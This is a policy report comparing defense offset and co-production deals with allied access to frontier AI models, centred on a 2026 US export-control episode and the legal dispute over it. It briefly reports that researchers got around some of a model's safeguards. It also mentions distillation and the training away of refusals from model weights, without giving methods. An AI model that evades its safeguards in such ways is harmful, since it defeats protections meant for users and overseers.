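# Defense offset and co-production deals as precedent for sharing frontier AI with allies

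## What offsets, co-production and access to frontier AI are

Under defense offset and co-production agreements, a country that buys weapons abroad also receives work, technology or investment from the seller. These agreements spread after the Second World War, when the United States armed its allies in Europe and Asia and let their factories build part of what they bought. In each deal, the supplying state must decide how much knowledge to transfer with the weapons, who else may get it, and what happens if relations with the buyer worsen.

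Governments now face a similar decision about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An ally that wants to use one often depends on a company in another country and on that country's government. This dependence became clear in June 2026, when the United States cut off foreign access to two deployed models from the American company Anthropic for 18 days. Arms suppliers have had decades to work out terms for sharing weapons with allies while keeping some control over them. The question is which of those terms would also work for frontier AI, and which depend on features of weapons that models lack.

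### Offsets

*Offsets in Defense Trade* (2005), a report to Congress by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defines offsets as industrial compensation that a foreign government requires as a condition of buying American defense goods or services. The seller can provide this compensation in many forms, including orders for local firms, training, technology, a new factory, and help with exports. According to the bureau's *Guidance for reporting on offset agreements and transactions*, virtually every country that trades with the United States in defense goods now asks for some kind of offset.

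A direct offset relates to the weapon the country is buying. When Spain bought 200 Leopard 2 tanks, the German manufacturer Krauss-Maffei agreed to co-produce tanks in Spain. An indirect offset is unrelated to the weapon. The French electronics firm Thomson-CSF started a garment business in Abu Dhabi in connection with a contract for military radios. Both cases come from *Military Exports* (1996), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

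In the United States, the company carries the offset obligation. A 1992 law bars federal agencies from encouraging offsets or committing a firm to one, and leaves the firm to decide on and negotiate them. The government keeps some control because technology offered as an offset may need an export license. On its current web page about offsets, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters of licensed items, such as missile technology, to ask for policy guidance before offering them, since a firm could otherwise promise a buyer know-how that the government will not release.

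### Licensed production, co-production and co-development

An offset is an obligation the seller owes the buyer. The next three terms describe ways of dividing the work on a weapon, and the seller may use any of them to meet that obligation.

In licensed production, a local firm manufactures a foreign design under license from its owner. For example, the American company Lockheed designed the F-104 Starfighter jet. Japan built its own version under license, and three European consortiums held licenses to build 977 more.

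Co-production means that firms in the supplying and receiving states share the manufacture of defense equipment. The standard example is the F-16 fighter, which Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway chose in June 1975. GAO's *The Multinational F-16 Aircraft Program* (1979) reports that the four governments ordered 348 aircraft, and that their industries were to make parts for those and for 650 more that the US Air Force was buying. The deal was also an offset, because American contractors had to place orders in Europe worth a fixed share of the price.

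In co-development, the partners design the weapon together, as Britain and France did with the Jaguar from 1965. *Pros and Cons of International Weapons Procurement Collaboration* (Lorell and Lowell, 1995) describes how the French air force wanted a trainer that could attack, while the British wanted an attack aircraft that could train pilots. The British view prevailed. Each country then fitted its own electronics, and France ended up with a costlier aircraft than it had wanted.

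Official usage of these terms varies. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls a deal co-production only if an agreement between governments authorizes the transfer of technology; otherwise it calls the deal licensed production. Lorell and Lowell group both under "cooperative production". The definitions above are based on who does the building, which matters more than who signed the agreement when the concern is know-how.

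### The two American sales channels

A foreign government can buy American weapons in two ways. Under Foreign Military Sales, the US government buys the weapon from the manufacturer and resells it. The buyer sends a letter of request, and the US government replies with a letter of offer and acceptance that sets the terms. The European F-16s were sold this way. General Dynamics built them for the US government, which transferred them to the purchasing countries. Under direct commercial sales, the manufacturer and the foreign buyer negotiate their own contract. The US government is not a party to it, but the manufacturer normally needs an export license from the State Department.

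Both channels are large. *Transfer of Defense Articles* (Arabia, Lucas and Vassalotti 2023) reports $43.07 billion in government-to-government sales that foreign buyers paid for themselves in fiscal year 2022, and $153.7 billion in commercial licenses. The second figure overstates the commercial channel's lead because licenses authorize sales that may not result in deliveries.

The *Foreign Military Sales FAQ* from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon office that runs the government channel, states that government and commercial sales go through identical reviews of what technology to release. Buyers in both channels also give assurances about retransfer, which means passing a supplied item, its technical data or products made from them to another user, use or country. A government sale of a major system includes training, spare parts and support for the first few years,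 which a commercial contract may leave out. When an AI company sells an ally access to its model under an ordinary contract, the arrangement is closer to the commercial channel, at least in that the company is the seller.

### Product, operation, modification, manufacture

Sharing a weapon can mean at least four things: supplying the product, or giving the recipient the ability to operate it, modify it or make it. The three abilities depend on two kinds of knowledge. Technical data is recorded knowledge, such as drawings, software and process instructions. Know-how is the practical ability to do the work, including skill that nobody has written down.

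South Korea's purchase of 120 F-16s, which GAO also describes, included both the first level and the last in one contract. Twelve aircraft were to arrive complete from the United States, and Korean workers were to assemble another 36 from American kits. Korea was to manufacture the remaining 72 itself, and General Dynamics agreed to transfer the manufacturing and assembly know-how for them.

Being able to operate a system falls between having it and being able to manufacture it, and is easy to underrate. An air force cannot fly an aircraft for long without trained crews, spare parts and technical support, which is why a government sale packages them with the aircraft.

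The ability to modify a system is harder to get. By the late 1980s Japan had built three generations of American fighters under license. It then agreed with the United States to develop a new fighter, the FS-X, from the F-16. The United States would not hand over the source code of the F-16's flight-control computer, the human-readable program that engineers need to change how the software behaves. So even after decades of building American aircraft, Japan could not freely alter this one. Lorell and Lowell estimate that the cost of the FS-X program grew by more than 100 percent. Japanese officials blamed the American refusal to share the code and other technologies, while American officials blamed Japan's extensive changes to the design.

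Building from someone else's drawings is a different skill from producing the drawings. Mowery (1999), in *Offsets in Commercial and Military Aerospace*, counts at least 44 American weapons systems that foreign firms built under license between 1947 and 1980. Most of this work began with assembling kits and moved on to making parts locally. Until the late 1970s the agreements included no system design data, so licensees learned little about designing the next weapon. However, Mowery notes that Britain, France, West Germany and Japan had kept their scientists and engineers through the war, so the licensed work rebuilt factories in industries that already knew how to design.

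### The counterparts in AI

There are also four main things an AI developer can share. The most limited is hosted access, in which the customer uses the model over a network while the provider keeps the model and can monitor, change or end the service. The second is fine-tuning, which is further training, for instance on a ministry's own documents, to fit a model to a particular use. A provider can offer this as a service on its own machines. The third is the model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The fourth is knowledge of how to train a frontier model. Some of this is technical data, such as code and recipes for preparing text, but much of it is know-how, such as the judgment to tell early that a training run is going wrong.

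The two lists do not match in order, because the equivalent of a delivered product is the weights rather than hosted access. A country that buys an F-16 has the aircraft in its own hangar, whereas a customer with hosted access holds nothing. The closest arms equivalent to hosted access would be a supplier that kept the aircraft at home and flew missions on request. Hosted access therefore gives a version of the second level, operation, without the first.

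| What an arms supplier hands over | Nearest AI counterpart | Where they match | Where they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | Model weights | The recipient holds the thing itself | Copying weights costs almost nothing; an aircraft needs a factory |
| The ability to operate it | Hosted access | The recipient gets the use of it | The recipient never holds the model, and the provider can stop the service at once |
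| The ability to modify it | Fine-tuning | The recipient adapts the thing to its own needs | A provider can allow it without giving up the weights; a holder of weights needs no permission |
| The ability to make it | Knowledge of how to train a frontier model | The recipient could build a successor | AI has no separate stage of building from another's drawings; training also takes vast computing power |

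The ease of copying model weights matters most. An arms supplier can release its technology in steps, starting with kits and moving later to locally made parts, and watch how the recipient behaves at each stage. Model weights are transferred all at once, and a state that receives them gets the product, the means to reproduce it without limit, and most of the ability to modify it, including by training away the refusals that the developer built in. The state does not learn how to train the next model, and in that one respect it resembles the licensed manufacturers of the 1950s and 1960s.

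Hosted access, by contrast, gives the supplier more control than an arms sale usually does. A provider that runs the model on its own machines can see how a customer uses it, while the seller of an aircraft ordinarily cannot monitor its use from a distance. This appeals to suppliers, but it means that someone else can switch off a model an ally has come to rely on.

### Why suppliers share, and what they fear

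The first American motive was military. *Arming Our Allies* (1990), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, gives building up allied industries and forces against the Soviet Union as the main reason for four decades of transfers. Common equipment was supposed to let allied forces work together and use the same supplies, known as interoperability, but it did so only in part. The F-16 gave five NATO countries one standard fighter, but buyers of the F-104 changed it so much that their versions differed widely.

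The second motive is to share costs, and its record is weaker. In theory, a longer production run makes each aircraft cheaper. Lorell and Lowell conclude that collaborations rarely saved as much as theory predicted, mostly because governments insisted on work for their own industries, which led to duplication. Co-production added about 5 percent to the cost of the US Air Force's first 650 F-16s, although fees the Europeans paid toward past development probably made up for it. More customers likewise spread the cost of training an AI model, but each additional user of a hosted model also takes up computing power that the supplier may want for itself.

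Sharing production can bring a supplier influence and sales. Licensed production let Japan carry more of its own defense while staying tied to the United States. A supplier that refuses to share can lose the order. In 1990 the Pentagon restricted the offsets on a proposed sale of F/A-18 fighters to South Korea, and Mowery suggests that this may have helped push Seoul toward the F-16.

Buyers tend to want something else. 

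*Improving Arms Sales, Technology Transfer, and Defense Industrial Cooperation with Allies* (Aldisert and Cook, 2025) surveyed states that have defense procurement agreements with the United States. Thirteen replied, and they wanted cooperation mainly to build capacity at home, more than to improve interoperability or deterrence. Lorell and Lowell found much the same among Europeans thirty years earlier. If allies have the same priority for AI, hosted access will suit the supplier's aims better than theirs.

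Suppliers fear that what they share will reach an adversary. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that American forces might have to fight countries that Europeans had armed, and pointed to the frigate USS Stark, which two French-made missiles struck in the Persian Gulf. Many European weapons contained technology that American firms had first developed, though the missiles that hit the Stark were a French product and do not prove that American technology leaked. With AI, a thief who copies the weights has the whole model. Hosted access reduces the risk of leaks but does not eliminate it, because a customer can use distillation, which means training another model on the first model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities.

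Suppliers also worry about creating competitors. In 1977 the United States sold Europe about eight times as much military equipment as it bought there, but a decade later it sold less than twice as much as it bought. The Office of Technology Assessment partly blamed American help for the loss of the US technological lead. Mowery is more doubtful and finds the effect of offset-related transfers on the large American manufacturers very hard to identify.

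The last fear is loss of control. A typical production agreement requires the original developer's government to approve any sale to a third country, but this works only as long as the recipient complies. A supplier can stop sending aircraft parts and an AI provider can close an account, but neither can take back what foreign engineers have learned.

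## How the United States controls allied access to frontier models

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic block foreign users. At the time, the government had no published rule on which countries could use which models. Until then, Anthropic had largely decided for itself which countries could use its models.

### Project Glasswing and the June 2 executive order

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it publicly. Partners in the program, Project Glasswing, were to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers got similar models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2, when the company announced about 150 new partners.

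The new partners came from more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others depend on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the list. It includes Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, as well as India and Switzerland, which are not US treaty allies. The European Union separately negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic worked with the US government on the expansion but, unlike an arms manufacturer, did not need an export license.

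On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, developers of certain advanced models may give the government access for up to 30 days before release so that officials can look for cyber and other national security risks. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Developers and officials can also agree on "trusted partners", organizations that get a restricted model early.

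Under the order, US officials see a new model before any other government does. The US government keeps secret, even from allies, how capable a model must be to be covered. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, objects more to this secrecy than to the review itself. The European Union can also demand access to models, but under powers set out in a published law.

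### The June letters

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. The government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release.

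Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces the main passage, which required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Under export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the letter also covered some of Anthropic's staff in the United States. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not.

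Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Unlike a manufacturer of fighter aircraft, an AI company with hundreds of millions of users may not know who its customers are. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, it could comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. American customers, the most influential people affected this time, would then have less reason to complain, and allies would have less support in opposing the order.

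Lutnick's second letter, of June 26, removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 organizations were approved, all of them American. French utilities therefore remained without access, although a French engineer at a listed American utility could use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which quotes the letter. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

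On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the license requirement after 18 days. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Later accounts disagree about some of these dates. The German Marshall Fund places the partial return of Mythos 5 on June 30, which is four days too late. HSF Kramer dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, when the model in use was Mythos Preview. The letters and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) support the following sequence.

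| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Open to a small number of Glasswing partners | Open to the public |
| June 12 | License required for any foreign person; off for all users | License required for any foreign person; off for all users |
| June 26 | No license needed for listed US organizations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff | No change |
| June 30 | License requirement withdrawn | License requirement withdrawn |
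| July 1 | Anthropic announces that access is restored | Available worldwide |

Not every ally got access to Mythos 5 when the license requirement ended. On June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when its international partners would get the model. Despite what the EU had negotiated for ENISA in early June, it was still seeking access on July 1, when a European Commission spokesman said it looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

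### The legal grounds

The Commerce Department, rather than the State Department, controls exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick relied on.

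Section 4817(b)(1) of the act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a license for a particular item when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This notice, which officials call an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately, without prior public comment.

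Commerce had fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. But an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power over emerging technologies. Mayer Brown identifies three other new features: Commerce treated a model itself as the controlled item, whereas an earlier rule had covered only model weights; it treated use of the model over a network as an export; and it applied a provision about certain countries to every foreign person.

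The worldwide license requirement seems odd because it covers friendly institutions such as the British health service as well as Chinese spy agencies. Commerce would probably justify it by the risk of diversion, in which something sold to a friendly buyer ends up with a hostile one. Arms suppliers have the same worry about retransfer. Semafor reports that US officials were concerned about Glasswing partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Such a partner could share its account or the model's answers, but it has no copy of Mythos 5 to pass on, and Anthropic could close that account. The risk of diversion is therefore a better reason to vet customers carefully than to require a license for all foreigners.

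Four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure, sending Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether Commerce had followed the steps in section 4817 for identifying an emerging technology, which include consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter. He said that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off that license applications do (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of such letters in general, but section 4817, which the House members had asked about, has its own requirements.

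### Weights and remote use before June 2026

The legal dispute is about the difference between holding a model's weights and using the model over a network. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the list of controlled technologies for the first time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing it. No new entry specific to weights has replaced it.

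The Commerce Department could probably still control exports of model weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) argues that weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. If Anthropic sent the weights of Mythos 5 to a data center in Germany, few lawyers would dispute that something had left the country. But the company's ordinary customers never receive the weights.

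Commerce had long taken a different view of remote use. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat remote access to software as an export, provided that the customer did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access, but the bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

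Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* interprets the text of the regulations. Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" only if there is a "release" of technology or source code, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Fable 5 users send questions and get answers without seeing the weights, design or code, so on this reading no release takes place.

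Commerce could reply that users can still extract a model's abilities by distillation. The essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. The analogy is legally sound but may understate the practical problem, since Anthropic has accused Chinese rivals of already using distillation.

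Rozenshtein considers another theory, under which some of the answers are exports. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks might qualify. This theory would justify a requirement to block dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreigners only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's letter was also about the models as a whole, and he did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

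Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the directive. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, which left little for the judge to cancel, but the government did not concede the legal point. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

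Commerce can probably stop an American company from sending model weights abroad, although it has no standing rule against this. Whether it can block remote use is less certain. The older opinions favor the customer, but a provider that receives a letter threatening prosecution is likely to comply before contesting it, as Anthropic did.

### Reasons for the order, and objections

The administration gave two reasons. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Officials were also reacting to a report that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, gave the fullest account, which Rozenshtein summarizes. Sacks said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic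 refused, and that the export control was a reluctant last resort. Kessler later said that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

Anthropic called the flaw narrow. In its tests, other companies' models and its own older ones could also do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If that is right, the order denied allies abilities they could get elsewhere, including from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing center had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The four House members requested the government's technical evaluations and asked whether other models had the same abilities.

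In response to the order, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, quicker warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which of these changes persuaded officials to lift the controls. Allies had lost access in a dispute they were not part of, and Anthropic made its promises only to the US government.

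Some observers suspected that the export control was retaliation against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. But the administration also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to release its GPT-5.6 model first to a small group of partners known to the government, which OpenAI did on June 26. The government was clearly worried about more than one company, although only Anthropic got a letter threatening penalties.

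More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican member, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. He expected further rules on the release of frontier models and referred companies to the June 2 order until then.

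### The G7 and the Five Eyes

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from June 15 to 17, while both models were off. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who once worked for Meta, said Europe could not keep relying on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, quotes her as an example of how even politicians friendly to the technology industry took the ban as a warning. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She told the leaders and the heads of the AI companies that both sides gain if Europeans can safely use the best models, because American and European financial systems are connected.

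Lutnick proposed giving privileged access to "trusted partners," which might be countries or companies, according to Reuters reporting in News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). If the United States trusts a whole country, that country's government can expect access for its hospitals and banks, but if each company has to apply to Washington, the ally's government may have no say.

The G7 leaders did not settle whether allies would get access to frontier models. In their published statement on the world economy, they asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and opportunities of frontier AI, and an existing group of cyber experts to share more information. The statement contains no trusted-partner scheme and no promise of access. The leaders did call on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions, but in a passage about energy and other commodities.

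After the controls ended, President Trump showed little sympathy for the Europeans. "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot," he told Axios, and he warned that Europe was losing its way as a place for entrepreneurs. Several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and other inputs for AI, so they were helping to supply the industry without knowing whether they could use its best products. Omran Sharaf, an official from the United Arab Emirates, asked that partners help set the controls rather than have them imposed.

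A firmer promise seemed to come on August 25 and 26, when interior and security ministers from the Five Eyes met in Sydney. The five countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) have shared intelligence for decades. In the communiqué, which appears in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), the ministers committed to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models". They also discussed which model features might call for extra government scrutiny.

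The wording commits the five countries to very little. The ministers did not say who would get access, to which models, or what "timely" means. They presented access as part of their work with industry, not as an obligation between governments. The communiqué also does not mention Commerce's power to require a license. The United States could send another letter like the one of June 12 without clearly breaking this promise. Researchers at the University of Surrey have since advised Britain to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of depending on commercial contracts.

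### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain soon had its own dispute over access. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. Testing is a narrower form of access than the Glasswing partners had, since the institute examines a model and does not use it to run a bank or defend a power grid. The institute would be a likely candidate if the US government were to trust any foreign organization with an unreleased model.

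On September 1, less than a week after the Sydney meeting, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that similar American organizations did get access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. In public, the British government was calmer and pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

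*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that by late September the White House openly wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the British did, "because they're American companies". Arms exports follow a similar order, since the supplying government normally decides what it will release before a foreign customer sees it. The companies were also withholding models from the institute altogether. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic twice in one month did not submit a model for British testing.

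The administration changed its mind within weeks. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

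The White House had asked the companies to hold their models back, which is a looser form of control than Lutnick's letters. A customer can challenge the legal basis of a license requirement, as Legion did, or apply for a license. Because the request offered neither option, Britain could only lobby the White House and the companies. A government with less influence in Washington might have waited longer.

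## What each side gives: offset obligations and AI investment deals

No agreement specified what the United States owed Britain, so Britain could only lobby for early access to American models. Buyers of weapons are often better protected. An offset agreement specifies how much the seller must give the buyer's country, sets a deadline, and usually penalizes the seller for missing it. Recent AI deals also include large investment promises, but in several of them the buyer is the one promising to invest.

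### The terms of an offset agreement

A government that wants offsets sets a threshold, the contract size above which it requires them. *Defense Industry Offsets* (Hobbs 2025), a dissertation on American policy, gives past thresholds ranging from $1 million in Brazil to $305 million in India. Above the threshold, the seller owes offset credit equal to a percentage of the contract price. Most countries ask for between 30 and 100 percent, and a few have asked for more than 200. A buyer can demand more than the whole price because the credit need not equal the value of what the seller provides.

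Governments also decide which transactions earn credit. Some accept only work on the weapon itself, while others accept almost anything. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, an arms company can earn credit by employing Emirati citizens, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Blissfully Blind* (2024).

The government applies multipliers to steer sellers toward what it wants most. The credit for a transaction is its actual value times the multiplier. Hobbs reports multipliers as high as 20 in Finland and as low as 0.1 in Norway. Governments use multipliers below one for projects they will accept but do not much want. Some countries let sellers save surplus credit for a later contract or sell it to another company.

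The agreement gives the seller a deadline, usually years away because large weapons take years to deliver. American regulations, published online in the eCFR, recognize "best effort" agreements as well as those with penalty clauses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade Twenty-First Study* (2016) found penalty clauses in nearly 95 percent of the agreements that American companies signed in 2015. Depending on the agreement, a company that fell short could owe damages, pay fees on the unfilled part or face a larger obligation. Some buyers held a bank guarantee.

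### A worked example

Suppose a country buys aircraft for $1 billion and requires offsets worth 60 percent of the price, so the seller owes $600 million in credit. The government gives ordinary credit for purchases from local firms, but offers a multiplier of 4 for the technology to repair the aircraft's radar, which it especially wants.

| Transaction | Actual value | Multiplier | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
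| Purchases from local firms | $400 million | 1 | $400 million |
| Technology transfer | $50 million | 4 | $200 million |
| Total | $450 million | | $600 million |

The seller has met a 60 percent obligation with transactions worth 45 percent of the price. Its own cost is lower still, because it gets usable goods for its $400 million. If it could have bought the same goods elsewhere for $380 million, the purchases cost it a net $20 million. The $50 million for technology is harder to verify, because the seller already has the technology and the figure is largely an estimate of what the knowledge is worth to someone else. Every $1 million of overestimate earns the seller $4 million in credit.

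Now suppose the seller transfers only $30 million of the technology. It earns $120 million in credit instead of $200 million, leaving it $80 million short. If the penalty is 10 percent of the shortfall, the seller pays $8 million. A company that expects the rest of the technology to help a future competitor may prefer to pay that. A penalty protects the buyer only if it is larger than what the seller expects to lose by keeping the promise, so the penalty must be largest for the technology the seller least wants to share.

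In the bureau's own, more extreme example, a company that owes offsets worth 120 percent of a $1 million sale can use a multiplier of six to meet the whole obligation with $200,000 of technology. Charles Wessner, who edited two volumes on aerospace offsets, told a House committee in 2004 that nothing was more misleading than offset percentages.

### What American companies have given

American defense companies must report any offset agreement worth more than $5 million and each offset transaction for which they claim at least $250,000 in credit. The Bureau of Industry and Security reminded them of these rules in May, in *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements* (2026). The bureau summarizes the companies' submissions in reports to Congress, and its website lists the 28th, from May 2024, as the latest.

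The 27th report, published a year earlier, put new agreements in 2021 at only $1.41 billion. Transparency International U.S. estimates that American companies took on between $26.1 billion and $34.5 billion in obligations in fiscal year 2021 from government-to-government sales alone. The bureau partly blamed the pandemic for its low total, while Transparency International U.S. suspects that companies are not reporting all their agreements. That may be true, but comparing the two figures overstates how much is unreported. Transparency International U.S.'s estimate multiplies each country's required percentage by the value of sales that the U.S. government had approved, whether or not the buyer signed a contract.

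For 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security first counted 50 offset agreements, worth 59.5 percent of the related sales, and later revised this to 45 agreements worth 58.8 percent. In 2015 companies signed 38 agreements worth 38.9 percent. A few large contracts can change the annual figure a lot, so this drop may not mean that buyers demanded less. The figure was 34 percent in 1993 and 125 percent in 2003, and it averaged 61 percent from 1993 to 2015.

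Multipliers have less effect in practice than the published rules suggest. In 2015 companies earned $5.3 billion in credit for transactions with an actual value of $5.0 billion, most of them under agreements from earlier years. Only 43 of the 651 transactions had a multiplier above one. The multiplier of 4 in the worked example is therefore possible but unusual. Across all technology transfers since 1993, companies earned an average of $1.20 in credit per dollar of actual value.

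| Kind of transaction, 1993 to 2015 | Share of actual value | Credit per dollar of actual value | Share of transactions with a multiplier above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases of local goods | 39% | $1.06 | 7% |
| Subcontracting | 20% | $1.13 | 9% |
| Technology transfer | 18% | $1.20 | 22% |
| Investment | 3% | $1.70 | 31% |
| Training | 3% | $1.65 | 34% |

Technology transfer made up 45 of the 651 transactions in 2015, or 7 percent, and 11 percent of their actual value. Buyers mostly received orders for their companies. They gave the highest credit premiums for training and investment, although a few transactions with very large credits raise those averages. By 2021 investment had become the largest category, at $2.1 billion. Investment can be working capital for a local company, which brings money into the country but not necessarily knowledge.

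The bureau does not ask companies which technologies they transfer, but companies have told it informally that they are less likely to give away cutting-edge technology than mature technology. This is unsurprising, because they choose what to offer and still need an export license for anything sensitive.

A foreign government preparing its demands can learn less from these reports than it once could. Defense companies complained that buyers used the reports as a "cookbook" for extracting larger offsets, and Hobbs writes that the bureau moved many details into unpublished annexes in 2008. A government negotiating its first deal does not know what other countries obtained, unlike the companies that negotiated with them.

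### Why the United States objects and buyers insist

Congress called offsets "economically inefficient and trade distorting" in the 1992 law that keeps federal agencies out of offset deals. The reasoning is that a government may pick a worse or more expensive weapon to get the factory that comes with it. The bureau also worries that contractors who buy parts abroad to meet an obligation may stay with the foreign firms afterward, and that technology transfers may create new competitors for American suppliers.

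The bureau's estimate makes the damage look modest. It calculated that export sales with offsets supported about 147,000 American jobs between 2013 and 2015, and that the offset work could have supported another 46,000 had it stayed in the United States. The second figure assumes that American workers would otherwise have done all of that work, which the bureau concedes may be wrong. Contractors also say that they usually cannot win a sale without an offset. If so, many of the 147,000 jobs depended on agreeing to offsets.

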